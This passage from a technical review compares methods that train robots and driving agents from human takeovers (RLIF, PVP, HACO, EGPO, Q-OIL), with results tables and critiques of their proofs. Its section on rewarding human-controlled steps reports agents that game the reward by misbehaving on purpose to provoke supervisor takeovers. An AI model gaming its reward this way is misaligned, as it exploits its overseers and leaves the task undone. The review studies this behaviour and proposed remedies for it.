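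A more basic problem with the comparison is that both bounds are for a policy that maximises RLIF's reward. The DAgger bound is for the case where the supervisor judges by the expert's own values, but DAgger itself fits its policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning. The two bounds therefore compare RLIF under a better informed supervisor with RLIF under a less informed one.

Luo and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions to show that the bounds are tight, meaning the loss can be as large as the bounds allow. Their calculation has a sign error. It sets the learned policy's probability of the good action δ above the reference policy's, when it should be δ below. With that corrected, the example reaches the bound, but for DAgger it again uses a policy that maximises RLIF's reward.

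The theorem also needs strong assumptions:

- Training finds a policy that maximises RLIF's reward exactly.
- The supervisor is right more often than wrong (β > 0.5).
- Neither the reference policy nor the expert would itself draw interventions, apart from false alarms.

The proof assumes a stricter supervisor than the simulations used. This supervisor intervenes if the agent's action is more than δ worse than the reference policy's action under the reference values, or more than δ worse than the expert's action under the expert's values. If this supervisor would never intervene on the expert, then the expert is never more than δ worse than the reference policy at any step, so V_ref − V_exp is at most δ/(1 − γ). RLIF's bound can improve on DAgger's by at most this difference, which is no larger than the error term can be. The theorem covers the case that motivates RLIF, a poor expert with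 excellent judgement, only if δ is large, which makes the bound loose.

The supervisor in the simulations compares the agent only with the expert, and the bound does not hold under this rule. A robot that copied a bad expert exactly would be interrupted only by false alarms, so it would get the best possible RLIF reward while doing the task as badly as the expert.

The bound would also be uninformative at the experiments' settings. With γ = 0.99 and task rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 100. A 3% threshold corresponds to a δ of up to 3, which makes the error term as large as 300ε. At that size, the term exceeds 100 once the learned policy differs from the expert or the reference policy in more than a third of the states. Two policies with continuous actions will almost never choose exactly the same action, so ε is close to 1, and the case for RLIF has to rest on its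 experiments.

### Results with good and bad experts

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation on a robot hand that turns a pen to a target position, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They trained experts of different quality for each task and ran 100 rounds of five trajectories. The pen scores below are success rates, and for walker and hopper a score of 100 matches a reference expert. "Random" means takeovers came at random moments, and "cloning" means behaviour cloning on the initial demonstrations alone.

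| Task | Expert level | RLIF | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 54.1 |
| Pen | 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Pen | 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 54.1 |
| Walker | 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 112.7 | 44.5 |
| Walker | 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Walker | 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 44.5 |
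| Hopper | 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 64.8 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 64.8 |

On walker and hopper, RLIF's score hardly depends on how skilled the expert is. With a walker expert at the 20% level, RLIF scored 102.9 and HG-DAgger scored 11.9. HG-DAgger trains on the expert's corrections, so bad corrections dilute the good demonstrations it started with. On hopper, copying those demonstrations and ignoring the corrections would have worked better on average than HG-DAgger.

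Luo and colleagues describe RLIF as two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variants. The task averages in their table give smaller ratios, from 1.4 on the pen task to 2.1 on hopper. With the best walker expert, HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored slightly higher than RLIF, though the difference is within the error.

The methods also had different supervisors. RLIF's supervisor intervened based on Q_ref. In the DAgger runs without random takeovers, the supervisor intervened when the agent's action was too far from the expert's, even if that action was no worse. Some of RLIF's advantage may therefore come from better timed takeovers rather than from how it learns from them. The comparison doesn't include a run of HG-DAgger with value-based takeovers, which would have separated the two effects.

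### What the random takeovers show

If takeovers come at random, their timing holds no information about the robot's mistakes. RLIF still averaged 90.9 on hopper with random takeovers, compared with 108.5 with value-based ones and 64.8 for cloning. Its lead over cloning was therefore 26 points with random takeovers and 44 with value-based ones. On walker, the leads were 23 and 59 points. On the pen task, RLIF beat cloning with value-based takeovers but did worse than cloning with random ones.

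Takeovers at random times can still teach the robot something, because RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover starts, when the robot is always in control. The expert's steps and the demonstrations get 0. Luo and colleagues describe three rates of random takeover. At the highest, the expert kept control for 12 to 16 steps and then gave the robot only one or two, which implies that about two thirds of the robot's steps got −1. At the lowest, the share was a little under one in five. A critic trained on these labels will learn to rate the expert's actions above the robot's, whatever they are, which pushes the robot to imitate the expert.

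The walker results fit this explanation well. With experts at about 110%, 70% and 20%, RLIF with random takeovers scored 106.5, 75.6 and 19.1. These scores are close to the experts' own levels and to HG-DAgger's scores with random takeovers. The scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 50 for the 70% expert, so the close match may be partly luck.

On hopper, the robot did much better than a weak supervisor, scoring 75.1 when supervised by the 15% expert. But it started with 50 expert demonstrations there and only ten on walker, so it had more good behaviour to imitate. An earlier version of the paper reports the same scores but describes the initial data as Luo and colleagues' samples from a 50% expert.

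A policy may also be able to do well on hopper without an accurate reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained algorithms on fixed hopper datasets in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had collected the data. Offline algorithms avoid actions that might lead outside their data, and this is enough to produce good behaviour if most of the behaviour in the data is good.

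This robustness probably explains only a small part of RLIF's score. RLIF keeps collecting new data, and Li and colleagues say that such online methods lack the robustness. They did observe it with IQL, an offline algorithm, but when Luo and colleagues used IQL in place of RLPD, the hopper average with random takeovers was only 27.5. Value-based takeovers did not help IQL either (26.9), so good flags were not sufficient without a suitable algorithm.

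Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms with wrong rewards as a standard check, to separate the reward's contribution from the data's. For RLIF, the most useful check would be a run with every reward set to 0. Another would keep the value-based takeovers but move the −1 labels to random steps under the robot's control. Random takeovers change both where the penalties fall and where the expert's corrections occur, so comparing them with value-based takeovers can't show which change matters. Value-based takeovers scored 84 points higher than random ones on walker with the weakest expert, but less than 5 points higher on hopper with the 40% expert. The hopper average is therefore poor evidence for learning from flags, and the results from the pen task and the weak walker experts are much better evidence.

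The penalties alone can't explain even the walker score of 102.9, since a robot that copied the 20% expert would have avoided them just as well. The demonstrations probably helped the robot find a better policy among those that led to few takeovers.

### When the supervisor's judgement gets worse

In another walker experiment, Luo and colleagues varied the quality of the reference value function. They trained Q_ref on data from a 10%, a 60% or a 110% expert and left the rest of the method as it was:

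| Expert who takes over | Q_ref from 10% expert | Q_ref from 60% expert | Q_ref from 110% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| 40% | 38.8 | 71.2 | 99.7 |
| 20% | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

(The middle row's last score is the one that the main comparison lists for a 70% expert, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.)

Averaged over the three experts, the score fell from 103.8 with the best Q_ref to 74.6 with the middle one and 50.4 with the worst. Poor judgement, meaning a worse Q_ref, lowered the score more than poor steering by the expert. With the best Q_ref, replacing the best expert with the worst lowered the score by 6 points. Giving that worst expert the worst Q_ref lowered it by another 69.

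The last column contains the same scores as the main comparison, so the 102.9 came from a supervisor with 20% steering and the judgement of a 110% expert. Some people may be like this, such as a passenger who can't drive but can tell when a driver is careless. When both steering and judgement were poor, RLIF scored 33.6, which is still better than the expert and HG-DAgger's 11.9, but lower than the 44.5 from copying the ten demonstrations. RLIF can therefore learn from a supervisor who steers badly, but it relies more heavily on that supervisor's judgement of when to take over.

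### Peg insertion and cloth unfolding

Finally, Luo and colleagues had a person supervise a real robot arm with two cameras. In one task the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and in the other it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. The person took over by touching a 3D mouse and returned control by letting go. The robot acted ten times a second for at most five seconds per run, and the tenth of a second before a takeover received the reward of −1. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations.

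The arm learned to insert the peg in six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold the cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials. RLIF is meant for tasks like unfolding, where it is hard to write a reward function for the shape of the cloth. Twenty trials are not many, though. A policy that succeeds 86% of the time would still succeed in all 20 about 5% of the time.

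These results show that a person's takeovers can be informative enough for RLIF to work. They don't show how much of the learning came from the timing, since there was no random control on the real arm. Results elsewhere have been weaker. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared RLIF with their own method, which also penalises the step before a takeover but estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. Their method's success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's. On a real robot, RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues think poor visibility and the precision of the task probably made the takeovers late or inaccurate.

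## Setting high values for human actions and low values for overridden ones

RLIF penalises the step before a takeover and does not use what the supervisor does next. But a takeover also provides a comparison between the action the agent proposed and the one the supervisor chose in the same state. Several methods train the function that ranks the agent's actions on this comparison, without first turning it into a reward.

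### Limits on a learned score

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, first presented Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) in 2020. Its limits apply to a score Q(s, a), where lower is better, and training reduces a loss that measures how far the scores break them:

| Step in the log | Limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor allowed the agent's action | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
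| The agent acted shortly before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| The supervisor took action a_h | Q(s, a_h) < Q(s, a′) for every other a′ | the sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a′)) |

B is a fixed threshold, and a weight λ sets how much the last loss counts. Unlike a Q-value, this score involves no backup.

A function that gives every action exactly the score B has zero loss, even though it scores good and bad actions the same. An implementation therefore needs a margin, or has to stop training before it reaches such a function. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one policy from the training rounds has a loss close to the best achievable, but for the same reason, a low loss does not guarantee good driving. The proof also covers training with the first two losses alone, so EIL can learn from emergency stops too.

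On a real one-tenth-scale car, EIL learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions after 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. HG-DAgger needed only 560 steps, 223 of them under human control, but its final policy weaved. Its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, probably because it had learned mostly from the supervisor's sharp swerves to rescue the car. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches in which the supervisor did not intervene.

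In these tests, EIL marked the 15 steps before each takeover as bad, the same number of steps that the car planned ahead. With a backup, nobody has to choose this number.

### A proxy value and a cost for takeovers

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, added such a backup. Their method, HACO, trains a critic that has no reward. For each step of a takeover, it reduces

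Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)

where a_n is the agent's overridden action and a_h is the supervisor's corrective action. This lowers the first value and raises the second. A backup then spreads these proxy values to other steps, with a bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration.

HACO also trains a second critic to predict the cost of future takeovers. Only the first step of each takeover has a cost:

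C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The policy maximises the proxy value minus the predicted cost, plus the exploration bonus.

The cosine reduces the cost when a supervisor takes over late and the agent is already correcting its mistake. But it ignores the size of an action, so the cost is 0 if the agent brakes gently and the supervisor takes over to brake hard.

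Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a person at a steering wheel. After 30,000 steps, about 8,300 of them under human control, the agent reached its destination in 83% of test drives on new roads. Without the second critic, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road and never arrived. With a constant cost of 1 for each takeover, it stayed at the starting point. Li and colleagues ran each variant only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation for total failure. Even the successful agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors, who usually rescued the car by slowing it down.

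### The missing next state

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), presented at NeurIPS 2023, needs only one critic. Peng and colleagues designed it partly to fix HACO's jittery driving and tendency to forget rare but important actions. PVP labels each corrective action with a value of +1 and each overridden action with a value of −1.

It would seem simpler to give the overridden action a reward of −1 and let Q-learning do the rest. The target would then be

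−1 + γ max_a′ Q(s″, a′)

where s″ is the state that the overridden action would have led to, which is missing from the log because the action never ran. HIRL fills the gap with the state after the corrective action, and SAILR with its invented final state. PVP avoids the problem by setting the value itself, which needs no next state.

PVP and SAILR both end up with a value of −1 for the overridden action. The main difference is that PVP also labels the supervisor's action with a value of +1. Peng and colleagues tried giving the +1 as a reward instead, but the agent then learned to misbehave so that the supervisor would keep control.

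### The complete loss

PVP trains its critic to minimise

J = E_H [ (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)² ] + E_all [ (Q(s, a) − γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′))² ]

The first average, E_H, is over the steps under human control and fits the critic to the labels. The second is over all steps and is an ordinary backup without the reward. In the second average, a is the action that the system carried out, and Q̂ is a slowly changing copy of the critic that keeps the targets stable. For driving, PVP uses an actor instead of the maximum.

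Without the labels, a critic that gave every action a value of 0 would satisfy the backup, so any nonzero values must come from the labels. The critic may not match the labels exactly, though, because a corrective action has both a label and a backup target. If the label is 1, the target is 0, and the two terms have equal weight, the best fit is 0.5.

During long takeovers, PVP's loss labels the agent's proposed action −1 at every step, even when it matches the supervisor's action. That action is then labeled both +1 and −1, and the value that best fits both labels is 0. HACO avoids this because its loss uses the difference between the two actions' values, which is zero when the actions are the same.

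### How the labels spread

Suppose the ledge is two steps from the delivery robot's fork, and the supervisor drives the robot past it but never intervenes anywhere else. With γ = 0.9 and an exact fit to the labels, the critic arrives at these values once the robot has learned the supervisor's manoeuvre:

| Step | Proxy value |
|---|---|
| At the ledge: the supervisor's manoeuvre | 1 |
| At the ledge: the robot's overridden action | −1 |
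| One step before: move to the ledge | 0.9 |
| At the fork: take the short route | 0.81 |
| At the fork: take the safe route | 0 |

The critic now favours the route where the supervisor had to step in, because the +1 propagates back to the fork while the −1 affects only the choice at the ledge. Earlier in training, when the actor would still choose the overridden action at the ledge, the −1 propagates back instead, and the short route is worth −0.81. The same interventions can therefore lead the robot to avoid a hazard at first and approach it later.

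The supervisor can prevent this by taking over at the fork too and steering onto the safe route, which gives that choice a label of +1. Peng and colleagues encouraged this when they asked participants to intervene whenever the agent did something they would not do themselves, and advised them to drive the first one or two runs in full. The labels could then cover much of the route. PVP therefore suits a supervisor who demonstrates the task, but it may mislead the agent if the supervisor only takes over near a hazard.

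### Bounded values and balanced batches

Multiplying out the two labelled terms gives

Q(s, a_n)² + Q(s, a_h)² + 2 + 2 [ Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h) ]

HACO reduces the expression in square brackets, which comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the values of actions its data don't support. On its own, this expression has no minimum, since widening the gap between the two values from 10 to 20 reduces it as much as widening the gap from 0 to 10. The squares in PVP's loss stop the gap from growing without limit, so the labelled terms are lowest when the values are exactly +1 and −1.

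Peng and colleagues think the lack of a bound made HACO's agents favour extreme actions. They trained HACO and PVP in MetaDrive with three control devices. People using a gamepad tend to push the stick to its limits, and HACO never reached the destination when trained with one. It succeeded in 14% of test drives with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel. PVP succeeded in 92% with a gamepad, 86% with a keyboard and 81% with a steering wheel.

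PVP also changes how often the critic is trained on human data. Once takeovers are rare, a batch drawn at random would contain few human-controlled steps. Peng and colleagues saw agents lose the ability to pull away at the start of a drive, although the supervisor had demonstrated it several times. PVP stores human-controlled steps in a separate buffer and draws half of each batch from it, even if those steps make up only 5% of the data.

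### Driving results

Peng and colleagues compared PVP with three other methods that learn from takeovers. One of these, intervention weighted regression (IWR), comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). It copies human actions but gives more weight to those from interventions. People supervised the training in MetaDrive with a keyboard and in CARLA, another driving simulator, with a steering wheel:

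| Method | Steps under human control, MetaDrive | Success rate, MetaDrive | Success rate, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 0.465 | 0.60 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 0.139 | 0.40 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 0.857 | 0.73 |

PVP used a total of 40,000 steps in MetaDrive. TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm that PVP builds on, succeeded in 70% of test drives after a million steps with a task reward. PVP also trained a driving agent in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with 1,200 steps of human control.

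The comparison with the other intervention methods is less certain. Peng and colleagues report standard deviations for repeated experiments, and only PVP's results have them, so they probably ran each of the other three methods once. The results are also for the best version of the policy saved during training, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates.

HACO's score of 0.139 is the hardest to explain. Li, Peng and Zhou, who all worked on PVP too, had reported 0.83 for it in 2022. Switching from a steering wheel to a keyboard accounts for part of the drop, but HACO reached only 0.355 when Peng and colleagues used a wheel. IWR also scored lower than the 0.64 reported in the earlier paper. With one person and one run per method, differences between supervisors could matter a lot.

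### What happens without each part

Peng and colleagues also changed one part of PVP at a time:

| Change | Simulator | Success rate | Success rate of full PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | MetaDrive | 0.220 | 0.857 |
| Batches not balanced | CARLA | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| No data from the agent's own driving | CARLA | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Agent chooses actions partly at random | CARLA | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| CQL's unbounded values instead of labels | CARLA | 0.266 | 0.73 |

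When the backup is removed, the critic learns only from states where the supervisor took over, and performance drops. This is the best evidence that spreading the labels matters. Leaving out data from the agent's own driving has a similar effect, because the backup loses most of the steps through which it could spread the labels.

The result for random actions may be due more to the supervisor than to the critic. Participants said the car swerved so often that they struggled to react in time. But making HACO's policy deterministic lowered its success rate from 0.40 to 0.20.

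The scores for these variants also lack standard deviations. The CARLA success rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test drives per trained policy. One more success would then raise a score by almost 7 points. The drops are much larger than that, but the order of the four CARLA variants means little.

### What a proxy value assumes

Within a state, the labels show which action the supervisor preferred. Between states, proxy values also depend on how far away the nearest correction is, as in the delivery robot example. Proxy values do not estimate return, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that the agent will earn a return of 0.9 or that it has a 90% chance of success.

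The labels are also only as good as the supervisor. PVP gives +1 to whatever the supervisor does, whether it is a careful turn or a panicked swerve, and keeps that label even after the agent has found a better action. In about 40,000 steps of human takeovers, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the trained policy's own action tended to be worth at least as much as the supervisor's in the same state.

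Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP assumes good human actions. They say that an appendix will show how poor ones damage learning, but the appendix contains a theorem instead of an experiment. It bounds the discounted number of undesired actions during training:

S ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the supervisor's error rate, κ is the rate at which the supervisor lets undesired actions through, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and ψ = 0.37, the bound is 2.85 out of a possible 100. The bound describes how well a person and an agent drive together. It does not limit the trained agent's errors when it drives alone, so it can't show how much harm a bad label does.

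Spencer and colleagues tested EIL more directly, using a simulated supervisor that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations and so allowed some bad actions and overrode some good ones. EIL learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. HG-DAgger also levelled off, so the problem is not specific to methods that score actions.

One way to correct mistaken labels is to learn from a second source of information as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* describes ICoPro, in which a person marks better actions on recordings of the agent's runs. A margin loss pushes the value of each marked action above those of the alternatives. The critic also learns from a hand-written reward, which may be imperfect too, so neither source has to be right every time.

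### Training robots in 15 minutes

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, took PVP out of the simulator. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the critic's loss and adds behaviour cloning to the actor's. The actor now minimises

−Q(s, a) − log π(a_h | s)

with the second term only for steps under human control. The actor therefore looks for actions with a high proxy value and also copies the supervisor directly, which keeps it close to actions that the critic has seen.

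They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive down a corridor using only camera and depth images:

| Corridor test | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
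| Avoid a walking person | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the other task, the robots had to follow a person. The four-legged robot succeeded in all 20 trials in which the person turned sharply at the start, which nobody had done during training. When trained with behaviour cloning instead, it lost the person every time.

The experiments show that PVP's approach can work despite noisy cameras and real delays. They don't show how much the proxy values contributed, because the only other method tested on the real robots was behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning learned from about 2,000 steps of human demonstration, whereas PVP4Real could also learn from the robot's own mistakes and their corrections. HG-DAgger also learns this way but has no critic, so it would have been a more informative comparison. In MetaDrive, with a program as the supervisor,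 PVP4Real needed fewer interventions than PVP, so copying the supervisor's actions, which PVP4Real adds to PVP, seems to help.

### Applying a correction to predicted states

PVP carries the effect of a correction back to earlier steps. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, apply it to later ones instead. Their method, PPL, predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating its proposed action, and shows this path to the supervisor. If the supervisor takes over, PPL assumes that the corrective action would also have been better in the next L predicted states. It has no critic. For each of these states s̃, it trains the policy with the loss

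−log σ( β [ log π(a_h | s̃) − log π(a_n | s̃) ] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the policy makes a_h more likely than a_n. PPL adds behaviour cloning on the supervisor's actions.

PPL gets around the missing next state in another way, by using a simulator or a simple model of the car's motion to predict where the overridden action would lead without carrying it out. With a human supervisor in MetaDrive, PPL reached a success rate of 0.76 after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes, compared with 0.46 for PVP, 0.11 for HACO and 0.01 for EIL. Cai and colleagues trained each interactive method five times, which makes their comparison more reliable than the one in the PVP study. But PVP had reached 0.857 after 40,000 steps in that earlier study, so PPL's main advantage may be that it learns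 faster.

Tests with a program as the supervisor show that the comparison between the two actions matters. PPL succeeded in 81% of drives, compared with 42% for behaviour cloning alone and 36% for copying the corrective action in the predicted states without comparing it with the overridden one. The preference loss alone succeeded in 4%, so PPL still depends on direct copying.

The predictions also spread wrong labels. A sharp left turn that is correct now may be wrong half a second later, once the car has moved. PPL did best in MetaDrive with L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and its success rate fell when Cai and colleagues extended the correction much further. They assume that the supervisor always knows and carries out the best action, and they tested PPL only in simulation.

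## Rewarding human-controlled steps, and why agents then provoke takeovers

RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover, because the agent did something wrong there. By the same reasoning, the steps the supervisor then controls should get a positive reward, because they show correct behaviour. This reward is meant to encourage the agent to act as the supervisor did.

Before settling on PVP's labels, Peng and colleagues tried a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The agent kept misbehaving so that the supervisor stayed in control, and it learned nothing useful, however much help the supervisor gave.

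With a discount factor of 0.9, a takeover that never ends is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If there is no other reward, driving perfectly without help is worth 0. The agent can't earn the +1 by copying the supervisor, because the reward depends on who is in control, not on how the car moves. The backup passes 0.9 of the takeover's value to the agent's last action before it, which is the mistake that led to the takeover. PVP's labels can also spread backwards, as they did at the delivery robot's fork. But rewards add up over a takeover, whereas a label sets the value of a human action to 1 however long the takeover lasts.

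### Takeovers that earn the task reward

An agent can come to rely on takeovers even without a bonus. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a car in MetaDrive with an ordinary task reward for progress along the road. The supervisor was a program that took over when its own driving policy would have been unlikely to choose the car's action. The car kept earning the reward while the program drove. With no limit on takeovers, the car learned to drive straight for the edge of the road, so the program had to take over extremely often. When the car drove alone, it went off the road every time, giving a success rate of 0 across five training runs, compared with 0.85 for the full method, EGPO.

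EGPO limits how much of the driving the program does. It maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] − λ ( E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] − C )

where cₜ is 1 if the program is in control at step t and 0 otherwise, and C is the limit. The multiplier λ works like a price for each step of help. The algorithm raises it when takeovers exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below, so nobody has to choose a penalty in advance, as HIRL requires. Simple updates made the price swing up and down, so EGPO also considers how much excess has built up and how fast it is changing. Without this refinement, the success rate was 0.67.

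Li and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they removed HACO's cost for takeovers, with a person as the supervisor and no task reward. They point out that HACO's proxy values describe the person and the agent driving together. An action that leads to a takeover can therefore have a high value because the person then drives well, but this doesn't help an agent that has to drive alone. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving method with similar proxy values, also has a critic for the cost of takeovers and adds another for the cost of disturbing the traffic behind.

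The EGPO and HACO papers describe these agents as deceiving or abusing the supervisor, but the agents may simply not have learned which actions are dangerous. An overridden action never runs, so the critic never trains on the crash it would have caused. A car that had never learned that the edge of the road is dangerous would also need constant takeovers and would drive off the road when left alone. Penalizing takeovers solves both problems, so its success doesn't show which one occurred. However, EGPO and HACO also lowered the values of the agent's own actions during takeovers, which should have taught it something about the edge. In principle, the PVP trial is the clearest case of an agent provoking takeovers, since the takeover itself earned the reward, but Peng and colleagues give no figures for it.

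### How a small bonus reaches the mistake

A bonus much smaller than +1, given alongside a task reward, might seem safe. Suppose that the delivery robot is 20 steps from the door, where it will receive a task reward of 1, and that each step under human control adds 0.1. With γ = 0.9, driving to the door is worth 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. If the robot heads for the ledge instead, the supervisor takes over for five steps and brings it back to where it was. At the start of the takeover, the five bonuses are worth

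0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 0.41

and the backup passes 0.37 of this to the mistake. The mistake is now worth three times as much as the delivery, and the robot can still make the delivery afterwards, or repeat the mistake:

| What the robot does | Value with the bonus | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to the door | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Makes the mistake once, then drives to the door | 0.43 | 0.06 |
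| Makes the mistake again after every takeover | 0.79 | 0 |

The delivery would be the better choice only if the bonus were below about 0.015, and this limit shrinks as the door gets further away. The calculation assumes that the supervisor steps in every time. If the robot sometimes carries out the rescue manoeuvre itself, those steps earn no bonus, and the average value of the manoeuvre falls.

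One remedy is to penalise the steps that lead to a takeover. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises several steps before each of the first few takeovers in a run. The last step gets the largest penalty, because earlier steps are less certain to have contributed, and all the penalties are small relative to the task reward. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) changes the critic's targets instead. It treats the corrective action at each takeover as better than the policy's own action, and uses this preference to correct the credit given to different parts of the run.

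### Q-OIL's two critics

Q-OIL keeps the bonus but stops it from reaching earlier steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues built it on the view that corrections are too unreliable to copy closely but still show the robot where to explore. The method trains two critics on the same data. The *task critic*, Q_TD, learns from the task reward alone by minimising

L_TD = E [ ( Q_TD(s, a) − [ r + γ E_a′ Q_TD(s′, a′) ] )² ]

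where a′ is an action drawn from the robot's current policy in the next state. This is an ordinary backup. The *optimistic critic*, Q_Opt, minimises

L_Opt = E [ ( Q_Opt(s, a) − [ r + r_bonus + γ E_a′ Q_TD(s′, a′) ] )² ]

where r_bonus is b for a step under human control and 0 for any other step. The second loss takes the value of the next state from Q_TD, which has never received a bonus. A human action can therefore gain at most b in value, and the robot's action before the takeover gains nothing. In the delivery example, the optimistic critic would rate the mistake at 0.06 and driving to the door at 0.12, as in the table's last column.

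The policy then minimises

L_π = −E [ Q_Opt(s, a) ] − λ E_H [ log π(a_h | s) ]

The first average is over all stored states, with actions from the current policy, so this term favours actions with high values under the optimistic critic. The second is over the human-controlled steps and makes the corrective actions a_h more likely, as in behaviour cloning. Teegavarapu and colleagues set λ to about 0.1 and, in most experiments, b to 0.025. In the tasks whose rewards they specify, the reward for success is 1.

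The separation is exact only if the critics store a separate value for every state and action. When a neural network updates its estimate for one state, its estimates for similar states also change, so some of the bonus can still reach steps outside the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as partly useful, because it extends the supervisor's hint to nearby states.

### Why the bonus fades

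Q-OIL has no schedule for reducing b. It samples training batches uniformly from the replay buffer, so the share of sampled steps with a bonus equals the share of all steps so far that the supervisor controlled. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that as the robot improves, this share approaches zero and the optimistic critic becomes the same as the task critic.

This is true on average, but not necessarily for each action. With an exact fit, the two losses give

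Q_Opt(s, a) = Q_TD(s, a) + b h(s, a)

where h(s, a) is the share of the stored examples of action a in state s that came from the supervisor. If only the supervisor has ever taken that action there, h stays at 1 however much other data the robot collects. The bonus fades when the robot tries the action itself, since each of its own attempts adds an example without a bonus. This suits a method that uses the bonus to encourage exploration. The robot has a reason to try what the supervisor did, and once it has tried it often enough, the task reward decides.

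The fading is also slow. The buffer holds a million steps, and the runs on a single robot arm lasted at most about 10,000, so every takeover stayed in the buffer. If the supervisor controlled a fifth of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, a tenth of the stored steps would still include the bonus.

A leftover bonus of 0.025 does limited harm. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments and a goal reward of 1, it could make the robot accept a delay of about two and a half steps when close to the goal, or about seven when the goal is 100 steps away. The imitation term, however, doesn't fade. Its weight is fixed and its average covers only human-controlled steps, so it keeps training the policy to imitate old corrections even after takeovers have stopped.

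### What happens with a single critic

Teegavarapu and colleagues show the leak in a 20 × 20 grid, where an agent has to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with interventions from a supervisor that sometimes makes mistakes. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited. The values no longer pointed towards the goal, and the resulting policy got stuck. With separate critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal, and the agent found an efficient path.

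They also varied the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program as the supervisor. Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable across this range. With a single critic, performance got worse as the bonus grew, and learning failed at high values. The discount factor probably explains this. With γ = 0.99, human control that never ends is worth 100b in a single critic. This is 1 at the smallest bonus, the same as reaching the goal immediately, and 50 at the largest.

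The bonus also depends less on the quality of the corrections than copying does. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the supervisor with a perfect one, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest supervisors, which completed the tasks only 42% to 58% of the time on their own.

### Results on real robots

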